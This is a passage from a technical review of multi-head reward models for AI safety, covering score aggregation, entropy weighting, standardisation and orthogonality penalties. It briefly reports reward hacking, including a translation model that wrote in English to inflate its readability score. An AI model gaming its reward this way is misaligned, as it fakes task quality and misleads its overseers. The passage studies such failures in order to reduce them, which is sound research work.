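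On all eight harmlessness tasks, ablation lowered the specialists' accuracies where they had been high and raised them where they had been low. General damage could also explain this pattern, because damaging any important part of a model pushes it towards guessing. The harmlessness models' score on harmless requests that sound harmful rose from 6% to 33%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

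The results on shared neurons are stronger. About half of the neurons in the two specialists' combined sets appeared in both, compared with 30% for random sets with the same share of neurons in each layer. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons found in only one specialist's set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is roughly twice as large as either single-specialist group, but that can't explain the whole difference.

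Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the two objectives seem to use some of the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, which is too close to zero to show much.

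### Harm type and severity in a classifier

BRACE, a harm classifier, comes closer to the design with several heads. In *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained it to predict whether a chat dialogue is harmful, which of five types of harm it involves, and how severe the harm is on a five-level scale. These outputs share an encoder, which serves as the backbone. BRACE isn't a reward model and its heads are more complex than linear ones, but its losses update shared parameters, as they would in a reward model with several heads.

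After joint training with the other tasks, BRACE predicted a dialogue's severity level less accurately than a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 81.8% with RoBERTa, and from 91.4% to 82.2% with the smaller ERNIE-Mini. Harm-type classification, however, improved greatly over the frozen encoders.

Yu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to competing gradients, and write that the harm-type update is "partially opposed" to the one severity needs. They inferred this from the fall in accuracy and report no gradient measurements. The loss weights offer a simpler explanation that fits the formula above. The two severity losses have a total weight of 0.15, compared with a total of 0.6 for the two harm-type losses, 0.3 for another loss that groups dialogues by harm type, and 1 for the harmful-or-not loss. The team also chose which version of the model to keep by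 its harm-type score on validation data. Severity accuracy could have dropped because training and model selection gave it too little weight, even if the gradients never conflicted.

One of their smaller experiments also counts against a strict trade-off. Adding a chain of linked intermediate tasks, each with its own labels, raised macro F1 (which averages performance over the classes) from 0.875 to 0.909 for harm type and from 0.357 to 0.463 for severity. There is no comparison with an encoder trained on severity alone. If that encoder also fell below 91.7%, the other tasks wouldn't be the cause of the shortfall.

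### Does a head measure what its label says?

None of ArmoRM's heads could dominate its backbone, because Wang and colleagues froze the backbone while fitting the heads. But the backbone had already learned from a single signal: which of two responses people prefer overall. ArmoRM is therefore an example of several heads on a backbone trained on one broad notion of quality.

An independent auditor examined the released model in an informal study that was not peer-reviewed. Across 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had score correlations above 0.7. But the heads' weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other on average, and the similarity of two weight vectors explained only 28% of the variation in score correlation. The auditor concluded that most of the correlation comes from the backbone, but did not test this by changing the backbone.

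Two heads can produce highly correlated scores even when their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, if both put a small weight on a feature with high variance. Suppose a hidden vector has three uncorrelated entries with variances of 100, 1 and 1, and two heads have weights (0.3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1). The weight vectors are 85° apart. Each score has a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from the first entry, which both heads use, so the scores have a correlation of 0.9.

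The auditor also trained a probe for each head, a simple classifier that uses a 50-number summary of the hidden vector to predict whether a response scored above that head's median. The probes were right between 73.8% and 92.3% of the time. Each score is already a weighted sum of the hidden vector's entries, so a probe with the whole vector and enough data could recover it almost perfectly. A head with random weights could pass the same test, so these results are not evidence that the backbone represents all 19 qualities.

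A proper test of whether the backbone represents privacy would train a probe to predict people's privacy labels. Even if the probe succeeded, the privacy head might be using a different feature. Suppose the hidden vector h contains a faint feature for revealing an address and a strong one for rudeness, and most leaky responses in the training data are also rude. A head fitted to a few thousand labels may put most of its weight on rudeness. It will look accurate until someone tests it on a polite response that reveals an address. A new probe trained on polite leaks would find the faint feature, so privacy is decodable from h even though the privacy head doesn't use it.

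To pass the auditor's validity test, a head had to score the preferred response higher in at least 65% of pairs, among other conditions. Only one of the 19 heads passed on 800 HH-RLHF pairs, but 17 passed on RewardBench. The head labelled helpfulness ranked 42.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs correctly. This may not be a fault in the head, because HH-RLHF mixes choices about helpfulness with choices about harm, and a head that measures helpfulness well will often score the response that raters rejected as harmful higher. Tanwar and Atanasova found this in their helpfulness models, which did very badly on refusals.

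The head names are a bigger problem. The auditor's labels include engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but none of these is among the 19 objectives listed in ArmoRM's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model* by Wang, Xiong and colleagues. Some of the results must therefore belong to heads with other names, and those for the "safety" head can't be relied on. The names for the five HelpSteer heads are probably right, since the one labelled verbosity correctly ranked 95% of 200 pairs of responses that differed mainly in verbosity. The overall pattern of angles and correlations doesn't depend on the names.

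Even the heads' official names can be misleading. In the documentation's worked example, the prompt is a request for synonyms of "beautiful", yet the code complexity head has the largest weight in the final score.

It is also hard to tell which parts of the backbone a head depends on. Linear attribution splits a score into one contribution per backbone component, which works because the hidden vector is the sum of the components' outputs, apart from a final rescaling. Nadaf compared this method with patching, which swaps a component's output between two responses and measures how much the score changes. He ranked 64 components by each method, on one pair of responses for each of three qualities. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so a component's contribution did not predict its causal importance.

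For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6, but swapping late layers barely changed the score. Swapping part of the first layer changed it by 30.3. Nadaf's explanation, that other components compensate for late layers, can't apply to the last one, since only the head comes after it. The last layer may add about the same amount to both responses. Three pairs of responses tested on two models are very little evidence, but they are enough reason not to rely on attribution alone when deciding which components a weak head needs.

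### Checks a developer can run

Gradient size is the check that needs the least compute. With linear heads and squared error, the formula for g_k gives it from the residual and the weight norm, with no extra pass through the backbone. Totaling it over each batch for each head accounts for differences in the number of labels. Taking gradients with respect to some of the backbone's parameters requires more computation, but it lets the developer add each head's gradients as vectors before measuring the length of the sum. A head with a large sum is steering the backbone, while one whose large individual gradients mostly cancel is adding noise. These gradients also show that the privacy and toxicity heads are in conflict if their dot product is negative in most batches.

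Angles between weight vectors take just as little compute to calculate, but they have a narrower use. Small angles suggest that heads have converged on one direction. Large angles don't show that the heads measure different things, since the heads in the example with an 85° angle still had a correlation of 0.9.

Developers should measure the correlations between the heads' scores on a varied set of responses and compare them with the correlations between the labels. If people's privacy and toxicity labels correlate at 0.3 but the heads' scores correlate at 0.9, the model has probably merged the two dimensions. If both correlations are 0.9, the developer can't separate the dimensions with this data and needs pairs of responses that differ on one dimension but match on the other. When three heads' scores all correlate at 0.9 with each other, one number per response accounts for 93% of the variation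 in their standardised scores.

None of these checks measures whether sharing the backbone makes a head less accurate. To measure that, the developer needs a separate model with the same backbone, trained on one dimension alone with the same labels. If the privacy-only model ranks 85% of privacy pairs correctly and the shared model's privacy head ranks 75%, sharing has reduced the head's accuracy. Several seeds and a large test set help, because with 500 pairs and accuracies near 80%, a gap of less than about 5 points could be chance. The test should include cases where the safe choice is to answer, because otherwise a single-dimension model that always prefers refusals can appear highly accurate.

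When there is a gap, refitting the weak head shows whether the problem is in the head or the backbone. The developer freezes the shared backbone and trains a new privacy head on privacy labels alone. If accuracy recovers, the backbone still holds the information and the old head was using the wrong features. If it doesn't, the backbone has probably lost the information, or at least no longer holds it in a form a linear head can use.

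## How does one head come to dominate the combined score?

The head whose scores vary most can determine the result of almost every comparison, even when every head is accurate. At equal weights, a head whose scores vary 40 times as much as another's has 40 times the effect on the combined score.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

*ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-head reward model for robot videos, which scores physical realism, plausible robot motion, task completion and visual quality. In its example, the physical realism head might learn to give scores between 0.1 and 0.2, while the task completion head gives scores between 1 and 5. If the scores are spread evenly over those ranges, their standard deviations are about 0.03 and 1.2.

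With s_k for the standard deviation of head k's scores, the variance of a weighted sum of two heads is

Var(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2) = w_1² s_1² + w_2² s_2² + 2 w_1 w_2 Cov(r_1, r_2)

The w's here are aggregation weights, not the heads' weight vectors. If the heads are independent, the last term is zero. With equal weights, physical realism then contributes 0.0009 for every 1.44 from task completion, or 0.06% of the total variance. For normally distributed scores with these spreads, the sum ranks two videos in the same order as the task head 99.2% of the time, and in the same order as the physical realism head 50.8% of the time, barely above chance.

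A head's influence depends on how much its scores vary among responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling compare responses to one prompt, so anything a head adds equally to all of them cancels out. A toxicity head's scores may vary widely across a dataset because some users are hostile, yet barely differ among responses to any one prompt. Its standard deviation over the whole dataset would then overstate its influence.

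### Rescaling each head

The obvious remedy is to standardise each head's scores before adding them, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied this in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is the number of standard deviations by which its total score exceeds the group's average. For large groups, they prove that the correlation between reward k and the advantage is

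(s_k² + Σ_{j≠k} Cov(r_k, r_j)) / (s_k × s_total)

For the two video heads, that gives 0.025 for physical realism and 0.9997 for task completion.

Their translation experiment shows how this can affect a language model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easy Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the team standardised each reward separately, the figure was 68.8%. With two other models, ordinary GRPO improved on the original translations, but standardising did better. The rewards came from separate scoring functions,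 not heads on a shared backbone, but adding them works the same way.

Standardising makes influence equal only if the heads are uncorrelated. Suppose three heads each have a standard deviation of 1, toxicity and discrimination scores have a correlation of 0.9, and privacy is independent of both. The sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 4.8. Its correlation is 0.87 with toxicity and with discrimination, but only 0.46 with privacy. In effect, the sum counts one quality almost twice. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, RDPO, that removes the correlations before adding the rewards. The risk is that this enlarges the small differences between toxicity and discrimination scores, much of which may be noise.

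The result also depends on whether the rewards are standardised before or after they are added. *GDPO* (2026) considers two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose one response fails on both. If a second response passes on one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes on both, they are 0 and 2. Standardising the totals gives the second response the same advantage in either case, whereas standardising each reward before adding gives it twice the advantage for passing on both.

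Even when rewards are standardised, a dimension on which responses rarely differ has little influence. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that a standardised reward's total contribution to training, measured by its squared advantages, is proportional to the share of prompts on which the responses differ. If responses differ on toxicity for 80% of prompts and on privacy for 5%, toxicity contributes 16 times as much as privacy. The paper proposes weights that compensate for this.

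That result suits rewards that are often exactly tied, such as pass-or-fail checks. A linear head almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so standardising can instead magnify noise. If a privacy head's scores for a group differ by 0.001 only because of noise, standardising gives them the same spread as a toxicity head's scores when one response contains a slur. A developer can limit this by using one standard deviation per head, calculated from the differences within many groups.

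### Training on the weighted total

Peng and colleagues tried to fix the scales during training. GPT-4o graded about 20,000 robot videos from 1 to 6 on each dimension. The team then picked pairs whose grades differed by at least 2 on one dimension and by at most 0.5 on the others, and trained the head for that dimension on them with a Bradley-Terry loss, L_D. They added a second Bradley-Terry loss, L_O, on the weighted total:

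R_total = Σ_k w_k r_k

L_O = −log σ(R_total(winner) − R_total(loser))

L = 0.6 L_D + 0.4 L_O

On a test set built from 300 videos that five experts had graded, the full model was right 85.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 75.1% without the loss on the total and to 65.4% without the per-head loss. The loss on the total clearly improves the combined score, but the comparison didn't measure score ranges, so it can't show whether the heads' scales moved closer together. The model may also have benefited from the pairs chosen specifically for L_O.

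The gradient of L_O gives some reason for doubt. With respect to head k's score for the winner, it is −w_k (1 − p), where p is the probability that the combined score assigns to the correct choice. If the task head already scores the winner 3 points above the other video, p is about 0.95 and the gradient is small for every head. Widening the physical realism gap from 0.05 to 0.5 would then lower the loss only from 0.046 to 0.030. The physical realism head gets a strong signal to expand its range only from pairs that the task head scores about equally or ranks wrongly.

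The loss on the total, L_O, can also make a head less accurate on its own dimension, because it raises every head's score for the winner. In the example of the neighbour's address, suppose raters prefer the response that withholds the address and makes the joke. L_O then trains the toxicity head to score the joke higher. The per-head loss works against this, but L_O doesn't change if one head's score rises and another's falls so that the total stays the same. Training on L_O can therefore produce an accurate total from inaccurate heads. L_O also favours the scales that best predict people's overall choices. If those choices mostly reflect task completion, the task head will dominate because that lowers L_O.

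The choice of weights still matters even with the extra loss. When Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train a video generator, replacing their chosen weights with equal ones lowered the generator's score on their benchmark from 61.9 to 58.2.

### ENCORE: weights from the spread of ratings

Developers can set the weights by hand, keep them equal, or search for the set that scores best on a benchmark, though Li and colleagues warn that such a search leaks test data into the model. They can also train a gating network like ArmoRM's to set new weights for each prompt. Some methods adjust the weights while the language model trains. As *CorrGRPO* explains, Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and enforces that limit by adjusting the weight on safety.

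Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, calculate fixed weights without any further training. With GPT-4's help, they chose their ten safety rules from a pool of 100. The 70,000 or so pairs that Llama3-70B-Instruct graded on each rule came from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The team trained a reward model with ten heads to predict the grades, using a Llama 3.1 backbone with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as a reward model. Then they calculated the entropy of each rule's grades:

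H_k = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of responses with grade z. If every response gets the same grade, the entropy is 0. If 80% get one grade and 20% another, it is 0.5, and if 20 different grades are equally common, it is 3.0. The weight for each rule is

w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/τ)

The constant τ sets how strongly the method penalises entropy, and the team used τ = 2. For three heads with entropies of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0, the numerators are 0.779, 0.472 and 0.223, so the weights are 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. A very large τ would make the weights nearly equal, while τ = 0.5 would give the first head 88% of the weight.

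The reason for penalising entropy is that rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on both together. The correlation also held when Li and colleagues used a smaller model as the rater (−0.94) and when they doubled the number of rules (−0.89).

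These correlations are strong, but each is based on 10 or 20 rules, and the same ten appear in every test. One of those ten, a rule about whether the response condemns violence, has notably high entropy on the combined data and may explain part of the pattern. Most responses have no reason to mention violence, so a rater has no clear grade to give, and the grades will be both scattered and unhelpful. High entropy might therefore mean that a rule often doesn't apply.

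Ties also affect the correlation. If a rule gives 80% of responses one grade and 20% another, about two thirds of random pairs are tied. The paper's accuracy formula counts ties as errors, which should make low-entropy rules look less accurate. The correlation is therefore more impressive if the team also used that formula for single rules. If they counted ties as correct, the ties themselves would produce some of the correlation.

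### Where ENCORE's gain arose

Li and colleagues tested the combined scores on the five safety tasks of RewardBench. The table shows the two tasks where the methods differed most. Do Not Answer contains requests a model should decline, and the other task contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Method | Do Not Answer | Harmless requests | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head, from an ordinary Llama model | 84.5 | 13.6 | 66.6 |
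| Single head, from a trained reward model | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten heads, one used at random | 66.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Ten heads, random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten heads, gating network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten heads, ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

ENCORE scores 3 points higher than equal weights, a net gain of 22 pairs out of the 740 in the five tasks. Of those 22, 17 come from Do Not Answer and 5 from the harmless requests. On the other three tasks, every way of weighting all ten heads scored at least 97%, which left almost no room for improvement.

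Accuracy on Do Not Answer seems to be sensitive to almost any change of weights. When Li and colleagues averaged five randomly chosen heads instead of all ten, it rose to 87.5%, most of the way to ENCORE's figure. But those five heads scored only 62% on the harmless requests, so their overall score was 84.3. Averaging the five heads with the lowest entropy gave 87.3 overall, so choosing heads by entropy seems to help by about 3 points on this test.

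No choice of weights did well on the harmless requests. GPT-4o, used as a judge without any training, ranked 95.6% of them correctly, more than 20 points above ENCORE. All ten rules concern avoiding harm or promoting safety and respect. None rewards helping with a legitimate request, so changing the weights can't make the combined score reward it.

On a second backbone, ENCORE scored 83.1 overall, against 77.7 for equal weights and 80.6 for random ones. The breakdown by task contains an error. ENCORE's five task scores are identical to those from the first backbone's experiment with the five lowest-entropy heads, and they average 87.3, not 83.1. The overall gain may be real, but we can't tell from these figures which tasks it came from.

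### Does entropy measure reliability?

Li and colleagues also give a theorem for the case where a developer learns the aggregation weights by gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, starting near zero. The gradient for w_k, the weight on rule k, is a sum over all pairs of responses. Each term is the difference between rule k's scores for the two responses, multiplied by a factor that depends on how wrong the combined score was. If rule k is as likely to favour the worse response as the better one, the terms cancel and w_k stays near zero.

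This is correct for a rule that carries no information about which response is better. But the theorem's term for such a rule is "maximally entropic", and the proof equates high entropy with effectively guessing. That doesn't follow, because entropy measures how varied the grades are, not which responses get them. Suppose a rule uses 20 grades equally often and always gives the preferred response the higher one. Its entropy is 3.0 and its accuracy is 100%. Now suppose a useless rule randomly gives 80% of responses one grade and 20% another. Its entropy is only 0.5, so ENCORE would give it 3.5 times as much weight as the perfect rule.

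The conference version adds that entropy is a "smooth proxy for informativeness". The correlations support this for the rules and raters that the team tried, but the theorem doesn't. The theorem supports learning the weights from preferences, and the team had about 70,000 pairs it could have used to do so. Fitting ten fixed weights to those pairs is the natural baseline, but the comparison doesn't include it. The gating network is more complex, so its lower score doesn't show that learned fixed weights would also do worse.

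A head that gives every response the same score has zero entropy, so it gets the largest weight. Li and colleagues argue that a capable language model would rarely give constant grades, and that if it did, it might be confident that every response satisfies the rule. They are probably right that this is rare, but such confidence doesn't help anyone choose between responses. A constant head adds the same amount to every total, so it can't change a ranking, though it shrinks the differences that the other heads produce. A head that is almost constant and otherwise random is worse, because it gets nearly as much weight and does change rankings.

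Entropy also depends on how common violations are. If 2% of responses leak private information and a rule detects every leak, its entropy is 0.10. If half of the responses leak, the same perfect rule has an entropy of 0.69, and its weight relative to the other heads falls by about a quarter. Giving more weight to rare violations may be good for safety, but the extra weight doesn't reflect reliability.

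Entropy weights don't correct for differences in scale, since multiplying every grade by ten leaves the entropy unchanged. Suppose the rule with an 80/20 split uses the grades 1.0 and 0.9, while the rule with 20 grades spreads them evenly from 0 to 0.95. Their standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.29. With the weights of 0.53 and 0.15 from the earlier example, the head with 20 grades still contributes about four times as much variance to the total, despite its lower weight. The weights also don't correct for overlap between rules. Four of the ten rules concern abusive or disrespectful language, while one concerns privacy.

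### Making a sum behave like "and"

Rescaling and reweighting leave one problem untouched. In any weighted sum, a high enough toxicity score can make up for a privacy failure. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a way to prevent this by transforming each score before adding:

u = Σ_k log σ(r_k − r_k,ref)

Here r_k,ref is the score of a reference response that is just good enough on dimension k. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r_k − r_k,ref) is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference. Wang and colleagues treat this as the probability that the response is good on that dimension. If the judgements are independent, u, the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, is the log probability that the response is good on every dimension.

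The logarithm comes from the RLHF objective. When training maximises a reward u with a penalty of strength γ for drifting from the original model, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by e^(u/γ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If γ = 1 and u is the log probability that a response is good, that factor is the probability that it is good. The trained model then produces each response as often as the original model would after discarding every response that wasn't good.

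The paper's example has two properties, which could be privacy and toxicity:

| Response | Probability good on privacy | Probability good on toxicity | Sum of raw scores | Probability good on both | Sum after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good on both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| Weak on privacy | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 0.45 | −0.81 |

The two responses have the same raw sum, so training on it would favour neither. With the transformed scores and γ = 1, training makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the other. Raising the toxicity score in the table from 0.90 to a perfect 1 would add only 0.11 to the transformed sum, while the fall in the privacy score from 0.90 to 0.45 subtracts 0.69.

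The transformation also breaks the tie in the example of the neighbour's address, even though the weights are still equal. If the reference score is 0 on every dimension, the response that gives the address has an 8.6% probability of being good on all three, and the response that withholds it has a 19.2% probability.

This protection weakens far below the reference, where log σ(t) is almost equal to t, so two failing dimensions trade off much as they do in an ordinary sum. Scores of −5 and −5 give a total of −10.0, and scores of −8 and −2 give −10.1. The transformation also doesn't correct differences in scale between heads. If a privacy head's scores vary by only 0.03 around the reference, the estimated probability that a response is good on privacy stays near 50% for every response. The method needs each head to be calibrated so that its score differences are accurate log odds. Independence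 is also doubtful for similar dimensions, because a rater who is strict about toxicity is probably strict about discrimination too.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with two separate 220-million-parameter reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums and counted a response as a win only if it beat the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. Some of the gain came from less reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors to get high scores), since the transformation caps the reward for very high scores. But the transformed sum also did better when the trained model had barely changed from the original and there was little hacking, so combining scores this way seems to help by itself.

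The choice of reference matters a lot, and in a test on helpfulness, leaving it at 0 gave worse results than not transforming the reward at all. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, which makes no difference to a plain sum but changes where the transformed reward levels off. The team used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and an estimated high percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt for helpfulness. The references work somewhat like weights, because lowering one dimension's reference makes its transformed reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other dimensions.

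### A later test with up to 17 rewards

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, combine standardising with a similar idea. They standardise each reward within its group of responses, then take a soft minimum of the M standardised scores Z_j:

A = −(1/k) log((1/M) Σ_j e^(−k Z_j))

As k approaches 0, the soft minimum approaches the ordinary mean, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest score. A response with standardised scores of 2 and −2 has a mean of 0, the same as a response that is average on both heads. With k = 1, the soft minimum is −1.3 for the first response and still 0 for the second.

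They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 pass-or-fail criteria graded by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, averaged over five training runs of the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of standardised rewards | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
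| Lowest standardised reward | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum's advantage over the mean is largest at the end of training, by which point all the methods had got worse. At the best point, its lead over a single overall grade is smaller than the variation between runs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the single grade did slightly better at the end, 0.160 against 0.152. Montero and colleagues chose the settings for k on the same medical task without a separate development set, which probably makes their method look slightly better than it is. The criteria measure the quality of medical answers, and the judge grades each criterion separately, so the results apply to safety heads only by analogy.

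Protecting the lowest score can increase the influence of an unreliable head. Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's labels with pure noise in a 3-billion-parameter model. The soft minimum gave that criterion 1.19 times the weight it would have had in an ordinary mean, and the strict minimum gave it 2.10 times. ENCORE is designed to reduce the weight of unreliable heads instead. A developer could combine the two approaches by lowering the noisy criterion's weight after standardising, but would first have to know which criterion was noisy.

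## What does an orthogonality penalty on the heads do?

An orthogonality penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the heads' weight vectors move away from right angles. It changes the heads themselves, while rescaling and reweighting change only how their scores combine. The penalty is meant to stop the heads from converging on a single direction, such as "generally good response", so that the backbone keeps learning something separate for each one. Most of what is known about its effects on linear heads comes from algebra. The measurements come mainly from image classifiers, robot controllers and ordinary language models, not from safety reward models.

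### Three forms of the penalty

For two heads, the simplest penalty is the absolute value of their inner product:

L_orth = |w_1 · w_2|

*ODIN* (2024) uses this form of the penalty in a reward model with one head for quality and one for length. It multiplies the penalty by a strength λ and adds the result to the main loss.

With more heads, a developer can add up the squared cosines of the angles between every pair:

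L_orth = Σ_{i<j} (w_i · w_j)² / (‖w_i‖² ‖w_j‖²)

Another form treats the heads as a matrix W with one row per head. The product WWᵀ then contains every inner product, with the squared norms on its diagonal. If the heads are perpendicular and each has norm 1, WWᵀ equals the identity matrix I. The penalty squares every entry of the difference and adds them up, which is the squared Frobenius norm:

‖WWᵀ − I‖² = Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − 1)² + 2 Σ_{i<j} (w_i · w_j)²

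Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, tested this form on the layers of image-recognition networks. They also tried penalising only the largest overlap.

These forms of the penalty can give very different values for the same heads. In the earlier example of conflicting gradients, the toxicity head had weights (2, 0) and the privacy head had weights (0.3, 0.4). Their inner product and cosine are both 0.6, so the first two penalties are 0.6 and 0.36. The Frobenius penalty is 10.28, of which only 0.72 comes from the angle and the rest from norms that differ from 1. *Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the penalty into a cosine part and a norm part, each with its own strength.

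The gradient of the Frobenius form for head i is

4λ [(‖w_i‖² − 1) w_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) w_j]

The first term moves the head's norm towards 1. The second makes training subtract from the head a little of every other head that overlaps with it. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 1, one step turns the privacy head by 4.5° and the toxicity head by only 0.3°. The privacy head turns more because its vector is shorter and the vector subtracted from it is longer. The same happens with the other two forms under plain gradient descent, so when two heads overlap, the one with smaller weights turns more.

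### How a head can shrink to zero

The inner product depends on the norms as well as the angle. Dividing the privacy head's weights by ten cuts the penalty from 0.6 to 0.06 without changing either head's direction. Setting the weights to zero removes the penalty, but the head then gives every response the same score. The main loss normally prevents this, but perhaps only weakly for a head with few labels.

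When the backbone is trainable, training can lower the penalty without changing the main loss. If every head's weights shrink to a tenth and the hidden vector h grows tenfold, all the scores stay the same, but the inner product of any two heads' weights falls to a hundredth of its original value.

Weight normalisation, which *ODIN* uses to prevent a zero head, separates a head's length from its direction:

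w = g v / ‖v‖

Here g sets the length and v the direction. If g is fixed, or if the penalty uses only v / ‖v‖, shrinking the weights no longer lowers the penalty. If g is trainable and the penalty includes it, training can still lower the penalty by reducing g. The squared-cosine form ignores length. The Frobenius form adds 1 for a zero head and 0 for a head of norm 1 that is perpendicular to the others, so it doesn't favor shrinking a head all the way to zero.

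The form of the penalty also affects how much one head dominates the backbone. In the earlier example, where the toxicity head's gradient was 20 times as large as the privacy head's, a strong Frobenius penalty would equalise the heads' norms and reduce the ratio to 5, while a cosine penalty would leave it at 20. As Wu and colleagues point out for image filters, a vector can be perpendicular to all the others and still have a weak output.

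### Why orthogonal heads might keep the backbone expressive

Each head's gradient with respect to h lies along its own weight vector, and the case for the penalty rests on this. If all the heads are parallel, a table of these gradients with one row per response has rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same vector. With K orthogonal heads, the rank can reach K, so the backbone can receive K separate signals.

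This is correct, but rank K doesn't require right angles. Two heads only 10° apart also have rank two. The angle affects the strength of the weaker signal. The table below assumes two heads of norm 1 whose errors are equally large and unrelated. It also gives the relative speed of learning if training could update h directly. In that case, errors the heads share shrink at a rate proportional to 1 + cos θ, and differences between their errors shrink at a rate proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the heads.

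| Angle between heads | Share of squared gradient in the weaker direction | Speed of learning what they share, relative to what separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.8% | 131 times |
| 53° | 20% | 4 times |
| 60° | 25% | 3 times |
| 90° | 50% | equal |

So the penalty could help a backbone learn how privacy and toxicity differ as quickly as it learns what they have in common. The benefit would be significant if the heads had drifted to within 10° of each other, but modest if they were 60° apart.

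The heads' errors must also differ from each other. If two orthogonal heads make errors with a correlation of 0.9, only 5% of the squared gradient lies in the weaker direction. Such a high correlation is likely early in training, when the model makes similar mistakes on strongly correlated labels. The penalty can't fix this correlation because it changes the weights, not the labels.

### Does training pull the heads together?

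Heads usually start with random weights, and random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a typical size of 1/√d. For 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, or about 1° from a right angle. Ten heads form 45 pairs, whose squared cosines add up to about 0.011. The penalty therefore has almost nothing to correct at first and matters only if training makes the heads less perpendicular.

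There are theoretical reasons to expect this when labels are correlated. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, analysed networks that predict several numbers at once with squared error. Their model treats each example's hidden vector as freely adjustable. It also includes weight decay, a standard term that penalises large values, on both the weights and the hidden vectors. At the best solution,

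WWᵀ is proportional to Σ_y^{1/2} − √c I

Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the labels, the power of 1/2 is the matrix square root, and c is the product of the two weight-decay strengths. The formula holds when c is below the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_y, which the team expects in most practical cases. If the labels are uncorrelated, the formula gives orthogonal heads without an orthogonality penalty.

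Suppose instead that privacy and toxicity labels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With very light weight decay, the formula puts the two heads 60° apart. Stronger weight decay narrows the angle until, when √c reaches 0.447, the heads are parallel and the model keeps only what the two labels share.

When labels are uncorrelated, weight decay can also reduce a head's weights to zero, which happens if its label has a variance below c. A yes-or-no privacy label that marks 2% of responses as leaks has a variance of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a label that splits responses evenly. The privacy head's weights would therefore reach zero first, and an angle penalty wouldn't restore them.

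The experiments support the formula, but only for weakly correlated labels. Andriopoulos and colleagues found the predicted pattern on four robot-control and simulated-driving datasets with two or three outputs each. The strongest correlation between any two outputs was −0.24. With equal variances and light weight decay, the formula then predicts an angle of 97°, which is hard to tell from a right angle. Nobody has tested the formula on a reward model whose safety labels have a correlation of 0.8.

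The 17° angle that Nadaf found in ArmoRM doesn't settle the question, because the ArmoRM team kept the backbone frozen while fitting the heads.

### What determines the rank of the features?

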